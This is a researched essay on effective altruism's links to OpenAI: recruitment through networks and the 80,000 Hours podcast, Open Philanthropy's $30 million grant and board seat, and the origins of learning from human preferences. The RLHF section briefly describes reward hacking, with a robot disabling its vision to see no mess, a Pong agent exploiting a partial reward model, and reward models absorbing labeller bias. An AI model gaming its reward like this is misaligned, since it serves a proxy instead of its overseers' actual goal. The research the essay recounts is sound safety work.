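This kind of hiring favours people with contacts more than Ziegler's interview did. Any applicant who reached that interview could try to write the code, but a stranger could not apply for a job that did not yet exist. There was also no list of rival candidates to compare Hernandez with. Hiring him may still have been a good decision, since few people had persuaded a hundred colleagues to practise forecasting, and OpenAI would probably not have found him by advertising for a machine-learning researcher.

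### From Oxford to the policy team

*Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin 2017) is an interview with Brundage, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, from the year before he joined OpenAI. He already knew AI developers, some of whom had taken part in his workshop on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI. He had also written the 80,000 Hours guide to careers in AI policy, which suggested working at organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI. He told Wiblin that policy jobs at the laboratories were "pretty competitive" but that more would appear as the field grew. The only vacancy he named was at DeepMind. He advised job-seekers to read widely, search broadly and get to know people in the field.

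It is unclear how much Brundage's post at Oxford helped him get hired. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he described his life before OpenAI simply as academia. His background in American science policy also gave OpenAI ordinary reasons to want him.

Cullen O'Keefe had stronger ties to effective altruism. In *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the movement's online forum, O'Keefe (2020) said he had interned at the Future of Humanity Institute in the summer of 2018, graduated from Harvard Law School in May 2019 and joined OpenAI's policy team that August. He was still affiliated with the institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. He had led two effective altruism groups at Harvard, was a member of Giving What We Can and called himself "an enthusiastic member of the EA community".

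Any company that wanted someone who had already studied the long-term politics of AI had only a handful of institutions to recruit from, so two recruits from one institute in about two years are weak evidence of favouritism. When Wiblin complained in 2017 that hardly anyone was hiring for this work, the only employers he mentioned were the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Brundage added the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a laboratory at the University of Washington and various university posts.

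Jack Clark, who managed the policy team, supplied a description of what he looked for, and it appeared in the same forum discussion. He wanted an "idiosyncratic specialism" together with verifiable interest in AI technology and some intuition for how it works. The team's specialisms at the time included:

- the long-term ethics of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly;
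- the geopolitics of computing power;
- how generative models represent different groups of people;
- "red teaming", or attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.

Clark was as happy to hire someone with industry experience and no degree as someone with a doctorate. But he insisted on technical familiarity, because policy staff worked alongside engineers on projects such as GPT-2.

None of this requires any connection to effective altruism. But in 2019, people who specialised in the long-term ethics of transformative AI came disproportionately from the movement and from existential-risk institutes. A manager who wanted that specialism would have hired effective altruists without trying to, while people with the other three specialisms could have come from almost anywhere. Clark's description is a manager's statement of what he wanted, addressed to readers who might apply, and it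 does not show how he chose between two good candidates.

O'Keefe and Hernandez, who were among the eleven colleagues left out of the earlier table, had both worked for an EA or existential-risk organisation before they joined OpenAI. Including them, at least seven of the nineteen people had ties to the movement by the time they worked there, up from five. Ziegler credited effective altruism with his choice of field, and he would be the eighth if that counts as describing himself as part of the movement.

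### The podcast as a hiring channel

Between 2017 and 2020, the 80,000 Hours podcast repeatedly interviewed people who worked at OpenAI, had worked there or would soon join. The interviews covered the research and, in several cases, how to get a job. The table lists six of the episodes.

| Date | Guests | What listeners learned about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Miles Brundage, then at Oxford | Policy jobs at laboratories are competitive; DeepMind has a vacancy |
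| 2017 | Dario Amodei | 80,000 Hours recommends the episode to anyone considering a career in AI safety |
| 2018 | Paul Christiano | 80,000 Hours recommends the episode as an introduction to alignment |
| November 2018 | Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson | OpenAI's safety team wants research engineers and a general software engineer |
| 2019 | Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark | 80,000 Hours promotes its guide to careers in American AI policy |
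| May 2020 | Danny Hernandez | OpenAI's Foresight team, which studies trends in AI, wants research engineers |

The November 2018 episode came closest to a recruitment advertisement. Ziegler said the safety team had about six members and would keep hiring as quickly as it found good people. It had just opened a post for a software engineer, who would need no machine learning experience and might build a website to collect human judgements or make experiments run faster. Ziegler invited listeners to email him for advice. Wiblin said it would be incredible to "fill out OpenAI with tons of more research engineers", and Olsson wrote a step-by-step guide to go with the episode.

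The movement also offered help with the cost of retraining. Wiblin told listeners who could not afford to stop working that Effective Altruism Grants might cover their living expenses when it next opened. A software engineer could therefore, in principle, get the reason to change career, the instructions, the introduction and the money from effective altruists. Neither guest mentioned having received a grant.

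Wiblin was also interested in jobs outside the safety team. He had heard people debate whether it was worth helping a laboratory make AI more capable in order to be a voice for caution inside an important organisation. Ziegler thought it was better to have more people there who worried about these questions, but that working directly on safety was significantly more valuable. Olsson was more sceptical, saying that "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan" and that anyone hoping to steer an organisation should first become an expert in how organisations make decisions. Effective altruists evidently saw a job at OpenAI partly as a source of influence, though Ziegler and Olsson disagreed about how much it would bring.

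80,000 Hours' policy episode, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, focused less on OpenAI. The guests compared working there with working for the American government. Clark, who wrote a newsletter himself, suggested starting one on a narrow area of AI policy. He said the political staff he met in every country wanted more to read, and that writing a newsletter would be a way to get to know them. Following this advice didn't require any knowledge of effective altruism.

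The podcast brought in at least one applicant. Hernandez told 80,000 Hours that Tom Henighan, his colleague on the Foresight team, "got excited to apply to OpenAI" because of one of its episodes. This account is second-hand, and Hernandez did not say which episode it was or whether Henighan might have applied later anyway, but it is better evidence than a download figure because it links the podcast to a particular person who got a job. In the same interview, Hernandez said that OpenAI was "definitely hiring" and described Ziegler's route as a typical way to become a research engineer. He recommended OpenAI's Fellows programme, which was open to applications, to people who had trained in another technical field and taught themselves some machine learning.

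Recruits who simply answered a job advertisement may well have been common at OpenAI, but public accounts would make them look rare because people are seldom interviewed at length on podcasts about being hired that way.

### Would OpenAI have hired them anyway?

80,000 Hours had a strong interest in finding success stories. Wiblin began and ended the 2018 episode by asking listeners to report any way the charity had changed their careers, so that donors would keep funding it. "If we couldn’t find out those stories, 80,000 Hours wouldn't exist", he said. The request was candid and reasonable, but someone who reads fifty papers and then fails the interview has less reason to fill in the survey than someone who passes.

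Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred listeners retrain, OpenAI hires five of them, and all five send their stories to 80,000 Hours, which publishes them. If three would have been hired without the podcast, it led to only two of the hires, and a reader can't tell which two. The stories also leave out the ninety-five who spent months retraining and got nothing from it. If OpenAI would have filled one of those two posts with someone just as good anyway, the podcast gave it only one person it would otherwise have lacked.

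80,000 Hours does not seem to have published a count of the people it helped into OpenAI, or of those who tried and failed. On its more recent page for people who could influence how AI develops, *What should you do next?*, the charity includes praise for its advisers and names former OpenAI employees who went on to influential work, such as Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. It does not claim that its advice got her the job at OpenAI or her current one.

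The people on the 2018 episode raised some of these problems themselves. Olsson attributed much of her success to luck, because OpenAI happened to need her skills the year she left her doctorate. Wiblin acknowledged the danger of "just sampling from the top". Ziegler mentioned a couple of good software engineers who had done trials with the safety team, found machine learning too painful and decided not to continue. One of them then went to work for MIRI.

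Ziegler also told Wiblin and Harris that he thought the safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least six months if OpenAI had not hired him. Few people are neutral judges of how easily an employer could replace them, but the claim is plausible because he was the team's first research engineer and it was still short of engineers months after he arrived. If there was no good runner-up, whatever persuaded Ziegler to apply gave the team an extra person.

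Policy hiring was probably different. O'Keefe told the forum that far more people wanted to enter the field than there were people able to supervise them, and that he considered himself very lucky. OpenAI could therefore presumably have found other capable researchers for most of its policy posts. If so, the network affected who was hired and which ideas they brought, but didn't make the team larger.

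OpenAI's applicant records could test this. They might show who recommended each candidate, how the candidate did in the interview and whether the company made an offer. If candidates with a recommendation received more offers than strangers who did equally well, OpenAI favoured people its staff knew. If it treated the two groups alike, but a large share of the best applicants came through effective altruism, the movement had mainly improved the supply of good applicants.

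However, comparing Ziegler with strangers who scored the same in interviews would miss some of the network's help, since he did well partly because Amodei had told him what to practise. A fair test would also require knowing who had written to OpenAI's researchers for guidance, and whether people without a mutual friend got equally useful replies. For a job like Hernandez's, there may be no other applicants in the records.

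Ziegler had a degree from MIT and a place at Stanford, and could probably have found engineering work at many companies. By his own account, he wanted this job because of effective altruism, and Amodei told him how to get it.

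## Why did Open Philanthropy give OpenAI $30 million and take a board seat?

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a $30 million grant that OpenAI could spend as it liked, and a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. Open Philanthropy then visited OpenAI's office, spoke to OpenAI's leaders, and consulted its own technical advisors, other AI laboratories and safety organisations.

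Open Philanthropy published a long explanation when it announced the grant in March 2017, largely because the grant was so big and its structure so unusual. OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication, so it is a good guide to what the two organisations thought they had agreed, but a worse guide to any doubts Open Philanthropy had about OpenAI.

### What the two sides agreed

Open Philanthropy would pay $10 million a year for three years. Good Ventures published the same terms. Karnofsky would join the board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work together with one other director, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. He planned to visit about once a week, for meetings of the whole staff and other business, and expected to argue for:

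- alignment research, as far as there was promising work to do;
- intensive analysis of the policy problems that AI might cause in future;
- high-quality basic research.

Nothing on this list required OpenAI to slow down, and basic research has no special connection with safety. Karnofsky wanted more work on alignment and policy at a laboratory that would keep advancing AI. Open Philanthropy also offered to improve OpenAI's connections with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar groups.

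Open Philanthropy was candid that it was paying for access. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but its main reason for the grant was the partnership with OpenAI, particularly the chance to "help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance issues".

### Why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a company or laboratory that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art, and employed some of the best researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind came closest to fitting this description. Vicarious, another AI company, might also have qualified, but published too little about its work for Open Philanthropy to be sure.

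Open Philanthropy expected organisations like OpenAI to matter for safety because they could give safety researchers a good place to work, make the subject respectable, and help to shape policy if transformative AI seemed close. It also hoped to learn more about the field and get to know its leading researchers.

Open Philanthropy could have pursued some of these aims by giving the $30 million to institutes that worked only on safety, but its reason for preferring OpenAI depended on how soon transformative AI might arrive. It thought AI risk would be a disproportionately important cause if transformative AI arrived within twenty years. In that case, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence over events than organisations that focused on reducing risk and did not build AI. It also thought it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, so it preferred a relationship it could use in many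 different circumstances to funding one line of research.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important, which was far from obvious in 2017. But a board seat would not necessarily give it much influence, because that depended partly on how much OpenAI needed its money. A laboratory that succeeds on this scale attracts other backers, and then has less reason to listen to an early one.

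### How much of OpenAI's budget did the grant cover?

The non-profit's tax filings, which the investigative news organisation ProPublica collects in *Openai Inc*, allow a rough comparison if we assume that Open Philanthropy paid $10 million in each calendar year from 2017 to 2019.

| Year | OpenAI's expenses | $10 million as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, before the grant | $11.2 million | 89% |
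| 2017 | $28.7 million | 35% |
| 2018 | $51.5 million | 19% |
| 2019 | $3.3 million | 300% |

The 2019 figure of $3.3 million can't be used for this purpose, because the filing covers only the non-profit and OpenAI set up its for-profit company that March. The filing lists much of the senior staff's pay under related organisations and gives a negative figure for ordinary wages. OpenAI as a whole certainly spent far more that year.

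The 2018 share may be too low. OpenAI reported in *Schedule O*, a supplement to its 2018 tax return, that an unnamed donor had promised $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. The sum matches the last two instalments of Open Philanthropy's grant, but $20 million is a round number that another donor could easily have chosen. If Open Philanthropy was the donor, it covered 39% of OpenAI's expenses in 2018.

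Open Philanthropy said it often hesitated to provide too much of an organisation's funding, but was comfortable with the proportion here because OpenAI had significant revenue from elsewhere. Much of that revenue came from Elon Musk. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawsuit, includes notes that Greg Brockman made in November 2017 after a conversation with Musk. According to Brockman, Musk said he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and complained that people whose names were on the website had given nothing. Musk also said "dustin donated but doesn't even show up personally", presumably referring to Moskovitz and this grant.

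OpenAI received $47 million in contributions in 2016 and 2017 together. If $10 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, that was 21%, and the 70% Musk claimed to have given would leave only 9% for everyone else. Musk was complaining about money at the time and may have exaggerated his share. Even so, Open Philanthropy was very probably OpenAI's second-largest donor.

### Was OpenAI really buying an endorsement?

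In April 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, and the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's approval. He was responding to people who thought Open Philanthropy had found a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that people would see it as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work on safety, whether or not that was true.

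Several readers objected in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and was getting the staff it wanted, so it hardly needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement. The same reader suggested more innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to give him a seat for free, but charged for it so that it could more easily refuse other people who asked. Another reader noted that having a billion dollars in pledges was different from having the money.

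Hoffman replied that the grant was a mistake whatever its size. If $30 million was a small sum to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy had mainly lent OpenAI its reputation. If it was a large sum, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand an organisation that, in his view, increased the risk from AI. He worried less about people who already understood the subject than about someone who, a year later, would see Open Philanthropy's name beside OpenAI's and take it for a recommendation.

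The tax filings show that the reader who doubted the pledges was right, though nobody outside OpenAI could have consulted the filings for 2017 and 2018 when Hoffman wrote. One year's instalment of the grant was nearly as much as OpenAI had spent in all of 2016. OpenAI therefore had an ordinary use for the cash, which undermines Hoffman's reason for thinking that it mainly wanted approval. His second complaint still holds, because a grant that pays for a third of a laboratory's work in a year helps it grow.

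OpenAI could have wanted both. Effective altruists started to join its safety team within about a year, as we would expect if Hoffman's worry was justified, but his explanation is hard to test. Open Philanthropy's approval may have made OpenAI look respectable to recruits such as Daniel Ziegler before they compared it with other groups, or it may have made no difference.

### Did the money speed OpenAI up?

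Critics of the grant also argue that it helped accelerate AI. If society needs time to make advanced AI safe, speeding up a leading laboratory even slightly could do more harm than a board seat could prevent.

Karnofsky answered this charge in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that, other things being equal, faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad. But he thought that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it was probably more concerned about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He considered it highly debatable whether OpenAI had done more harm than good. He added that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, so people should not judge it as simply a donation to speed up research.

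But the grant could have effects beyond its purpose, because OpenAI could spend the money on anything. Karnofsky's defence is therefore strongest if OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere.

Some of the grant's defenders think OpenAI would have existed without Open Philanthropy and would have raised its next round of money sooner, probably by setting up its for-profit company earlier. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $30 million would last about seven months. Without the grant, if everything else had stayed the same, OpenAI might have turned to investors in the summer of 2018 instead of March 2019. The grant could then even have slowed OpenAI down by delaying its access to much larger sums.

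The opposing argument is that investors only pay for impressive results, and a laboratory with less money has fewer chances to produce one. Critics have compared this kind of research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of the breakthrough that investors are waiting for. OpenAI's other donors gave it roughly $105 million in its years as a charity, enough for 105 experiments, and Open Philanthropy's grant pays for 30 more. The chance of at least one breakthrough rises from about 65% to about 74%:

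$$1-0.99^{105}\approx 0.65 \qquad\qquad 1-0.99^{135}\approx 0.74$$

The budgets in this example resemble real ones, but the cost and the odds are invented. If the odds were much better, the extra 30 experiments would make almost no difference. The example also assumes that nobody would have replaced the missing $30 million, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Documents from the time partly support both sides. In the notes of November 2017, Brockman put OpenAI's needs for 2018 at no more than $150 million and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". He was writing privately and had no reason to play down the value of money. But Open Philanthropy had by then promised OpenAI $10 million a year. His remark suggests that an extra donation would have made little difference, though OpenAI could still have moved more slowly if Open Philanthropy had never given anything.

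OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 shows that the non-profit ended the year with assets of $25.9 million, enough for about six months at that year's rate of spending, and debts of $23.8 million. Yet Altman told Musk that December that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth", in an email that OpenAI later published. If it did, it could have managed without a grant that covered seven months of spending. But Altman may have been counting promised donations, which OpenAI left out of its tax returns until they arrived, or money he expected from investors.

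Without Open Philanthropy's first two instalments or a replacement for them, those assets would have shrunk to $5.9 million, and OpenAI would have needed to cut its spending or find other funding. Musk was not a dependable funder. In September 2017, during a dispute over control of a proposed for-profit company, he told his colleagues that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. That same week, however, Altman thought he saw a definite path to raising tens of millions of dollars in donations.

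If Altman was right, OpenAI could have filled a gap of $10 million a year, though its leaders would have had to spend time raising the money. In that case, the grant probably had little effect on the speed of OpenAI's research, and it is hard to say whether that effect was positive or negative. This defence of the grant does not show that it had no effect, because it is not easy to find a new donor while quarrelling with the old one.

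### Conflicts of interest

At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano and was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Karnofsky, who would represent Open Philanthropy on OpenAI's board, was therefore about to become the brother-in-law of a senior OpenAI employee.

Critics see a conflict of interest here, which could have affected both the decision to make the grant and Karnofsky's work afterwards. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisors worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say which advisors it had asked, or whether Karnofsky had taken part in approving the grant. As a board member, he shared responsibility for overseeing safety at a laboratory where his future brother-in-law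 led the safety team. A director in that position might find it hard to be strict, although there is no evidence that Karnofsky was lenient.

Open Philanthropy presented these ties partly as an advantage. It expected the existing informal relationships and the organisations' shared location in San Francisco to help them communicate. It later argued more generally, in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, that it would miss some of its best opportunities if it refused every grant that involved a personal connection. Instead, the staff member who investigates a grant must tell the decision-makers about any relationship that might matter, and they take it into account before approving the grant.

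This answer is reasonable for the advisors. Very few people in 2017 knew both machine learning and the arguments about existential risk, and many of them knew each other, so a funder that avoided its staff's friends would have had trouble finding competent advisors. The answer is less convincing for the board seat. Open Philanthropy could have sent someone without family ties to OpenAI's staff, although someone less senior might have had less influence there. Internal disclosure is also a weaker safeguard when the executive director is the one disclosing a relationship, because the colleagues who assess it may report to him.

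Critics learned about the conflict of interest largely from Open Philanthropy's own disclosure, which it left online after August 2017, when it stopped publishing such relationships by default. It kept old disclosures only where people had already discussed them in public or where readers needed them to understand the basic case for a grant. It did not say which reason applied to OpenAI.

### What did Karnofsky do on the board?

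Karnofsky appears as an unpaid director in every OpenAI tax filing from 2017 to 2021. He had one vote on a board whose size varied considerably. John Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, reconstructs the membership from tax filings and old copies of OpenAI's website. By Loeber's count, Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Musk left in February 2018, Karnofsky was briefly one of four, alongside OpenAI co-founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. By the end of 2020 he was one of eight.

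The clearest glimpse of what Karnofsky did with this position comes from Musk's lawsuit. In September 2017, talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company had just broken down. Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison to OpenAI, emailed Musk on 22 September that Altman had said "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). According to this account, Karnofsky had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

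Zilis was relaying what Altman had told her about Karnofsky. Altman was also telling Musk, through her, that he was happy to keep the non-profit, so he had some reason to make its prospects look good. If the account is accurate, Karnofsky was trying to influence the most important decision before the board, and was prepared to discuss spending over three times the original grant to do it.

OpenAI remained a non-profit for another eighteen months, but Karnofsky's objection was at most one of the reasons. The talks had collapsed because the other founders would not give Musk control. OpenAI never received the $100 million, at least not as a donation. Contributions to the non-profit from all donors totaled $86 million from 2018 to 2020. OpenAI created its for-profit company in March 2019, while Karnofsky was a director. If the board held a vote, how he voted is not public.

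There is even less evidence about his influence on safety work. Defenders of the grant credit him in general terms with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. In January 2018, ten months after the grant, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI must "put increasing effort into the safety/control problem". Karnofsky had planned to argue for this, but Brockman could easily have reached the same view without him, since OpenAI's founders had worried about safety from the beginning. In the same exchange, Musk called the board situation "very weak" and asked for highly credible people to join the board, but he didn't criticize any member by name.

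Two other former directors gave evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported that the jury watched a video deposition in which Helen Toner said safety had a lower priority once OpenAI included a for-profit company than under the non-profit structure. Tasha McCauley, who served alongside Karnofsky, echoed her concerns. Both women belonged to the board that dismissed Altman, so neither is a neutral witness. If they are right, Karnofsky had good reason to be irked in 2017, and his presence on the board did not prevent the outcome he seems to have feared.

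### Karnofsky's departure and Helen Toner

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, according to Loeber, who could not find an exact date or an announcement. OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from the list of directors on its website in October or November. Loeber writes, without giving a source, that Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. The explanation is plausible, but the Amodeis had begun to leave OpenAI in late 2020, so Karnofsky apparently remained a director for months after his wife had started work on a rival company.

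OpenAI (2021) announced on 8 September that Toner was joining the board. She was director of strategy at Georgetown's CSET and had worked for Open Philanthropy. Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI".

Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose Toner to take over his seat. The timing and her earlier job support this, but his reasoning also rests partly on Open Philanthropy's seat seeming permanent. A reader who commented on his timeline disagreed, writing that the agreement had covered only three years and had long since expired. If so, Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have insisted on her. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant gives a three-year term for the money but none for the seat. Karnofsky told Patel that the grant had secured a seat "for a few years", which supports the reader's account.

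Karnofsky stayed on the board for about a year and a half after the three years were up. OpenAI's other directors presumably kept him because they wanted to, or because nobody had raised the matter. The network's connection with the board did not end with him or Toner. OpenAI appointed Christiano to the board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

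### The review that Open Philanthropy planned

Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would review the grant informally every year and more thoroughly at the end of the three years, when it would consider a renewal. It wanted to know whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did or had changed Open Philanthropy's own thinking. It would also ask whether OpenAI was still among the few leading AI laboratories, and how far the two organisations agreed about the main risks.

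The main test for renewing the grant would be whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks from advanced AI", whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it to become one, or both. OpenAI could therefore have passed even if Open Philanthropy had not influenced it at all.

Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published any of these reviews, and its account of the grant still included no follow-up in November 2025. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, since directors can rarely disclose what happens in board meetings. But Open Philanthropy could have published its opinion of OpenAI, or of how accurate its own forecasts had been, without revealing what other directors said.

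The tax filings show that Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant on the same terms. OpenAI's non-profit received $2.7 million in contributions in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021, too little to include another $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy may have been disappointed with the partnership, but it is at least as likely that OpenAI no longer needed a donor because it could now raise money from investors.

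## How did the safety team train systems from human judgements?

Much of the safety team's research agenda came from outside OpenAI. In June 2016, nine months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. Only one of the six authors, John Schulman, listed OpenAI as his employer. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, a Google AI laboratory, and Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford. Paul Christiano was at Berkeley, although he did some of his work on the paper as a contractor at OpenAI. A year later, Amodei and Christiano were both at OpenAI and had run experiments on one of the five problems.

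### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that results from poor design. It illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and nobody thought to forbid it.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
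- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and nobody has time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration.** It should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom worried about badly chosen goals, and reward hacking is a small version of that problem. Amodei and his co-authors cited the book for an example of the "extreme scenarios" that dominated public discussion. They thought researchers could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, which tended to encourage imprecise speculation. They also noted that the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had studied related questions, but with little attention to modern machine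 learning.

A researcher who found talk of extinction silly could therefore still work on how to stop a robot from hiding a mess instead of cleaning it up. The authors still had the larger worry, since they expected these problems to matter more as AI became more capable. But they were betting that the small problems and the large one had similar solutions, which nobody could test in 2016.

The paper had connections to effective altruism. Christiano's work was supported by a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Musk had funded the grant programme and Amodei had helped to review applications, though it is unclear whether he assessed Christiano's. The acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky and Giving What We Can co-founder Toby Ord, as well as Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, DeepMind's Shane Legg and Google's Jeff Dean. Leading machine-learning researchers were evidently willing to comment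 on a safety paper when it was about their own field.

The list sorts accidents by the stage of technical design where something went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real cases and looked for what such frameworks don't adequately address. A list sorted this way has no obvious category for an accident that happens because a manager buys a system that works as designed and uses it for the wrong job.

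Scalable oversight led most directly to OpenAI's later experiments. The 2016 paper proposed an agent (a system that takes actions) that would see its reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. Researchers could test this on Atari video games, and if the agent needed few enough rewards, a person could supply them directly. Simulated or real robots would be a natural next step.

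### Learning a goal from pairs of clips

Reinforcement learning works well for games because they have a score that the agent can learn to raise. But nobody knows how to write a formula that scores a robot's attempt to scramble an egg, and a rough formula can lead to reward hacking.

The 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* replaced the formula with people's judgements. Christiano and Amodei worked on it at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, listed no employer. The six wanted a method for tasks that people can judge but can't necessarily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with a body very unlike a human's.

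Asking a person to score everything would take far too long, because these agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The team's solution was to train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. Training goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, at first very badly.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call them equal or say that they are impossible to compare.
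3. The reward model adjusts to fit the person's choices so far.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the agent to raise the score that the reward model gives it.
5. The agent, now slightly better, produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

In practice these steps run at the same time. The agent never sees the game's real score.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number. If the numbers for clip A add up to $R_A$ and those for clip B add up to $R_B$, the predicted probability that a person will prefer A is

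$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

Suppose clip A totals 2 and clip B totals 1. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}=\frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72}\approx 0.73$$

Only the difference between the totals matters, so 102 and 101 would give the same answer. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts who will win.

The reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total penalty, which raises the scores of the kinds of clip that people choose.

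The formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. But people sometimes get bored and press the wrong button, so the team assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the prediction above from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71, and prevents any prediction from exceeding 0.95.

This allows for carelessness but not for bias. If every labeller prefers longer answers for no good reason, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, and more comparisons will reinforce the error. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmark tests for such methods, similarly cautions that ignoring people's irrationality and systematic biases could lead to poor estimates of their preferences.

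To decide which clips to show, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the data and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, describes the ideal as asking the question whose answer would be most informative, and treats this as an important unsolved problem.

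### Backflips and Atari

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games; as good as the real score, or better, on some |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
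| Driving level with other cars in the game *Enduro* | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeds, but changes of background confuse it |

The backflip became the best-known result. Daniel Ziegler, who joined the safety team the following year, told Wiblin and Harris that the robot was "just like a big leg basically". He said it was tricky to write a rule that rewards a backflip, and much more effective to ask a person a few hundred times which of two attempts looked better. The 900 comparisons took less than four seconds each on average.

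On most of the standard tasks, contractors compared the clips. They knew nothing about the algorithm and had read only a sentence or two about the goal, which supports Christiano and colleagues' claim that non-experts could teach the agents. The evidence is weaker for the backflip and the other two new behaviours, because the researchers compared those clips themselves. The researchers also ran each human-feedback experiment on the standard tasks only once, but averaged three or five runs for the alternatives, so small differences in the results mean little.

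Agents sometimes learned better from human judgements than from a game's real score. In *Enduro*, a racing game, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The contractors gave credit for getting closer to other cars, and the agent trained on their judgements did better than the same kind of agent trained on the game's points.

The method also failed at times. In *Q\*bert*, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In *Pong*, the researchers tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only part of the game, and the agent optimised that part. The researchers concluded that people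 need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

They estimated that training an agent to play an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the American minimum wage. Human judgement had become cheap enough to use on serious systems, as long as people could judge the task in a few seconds.

### From robots to sentences

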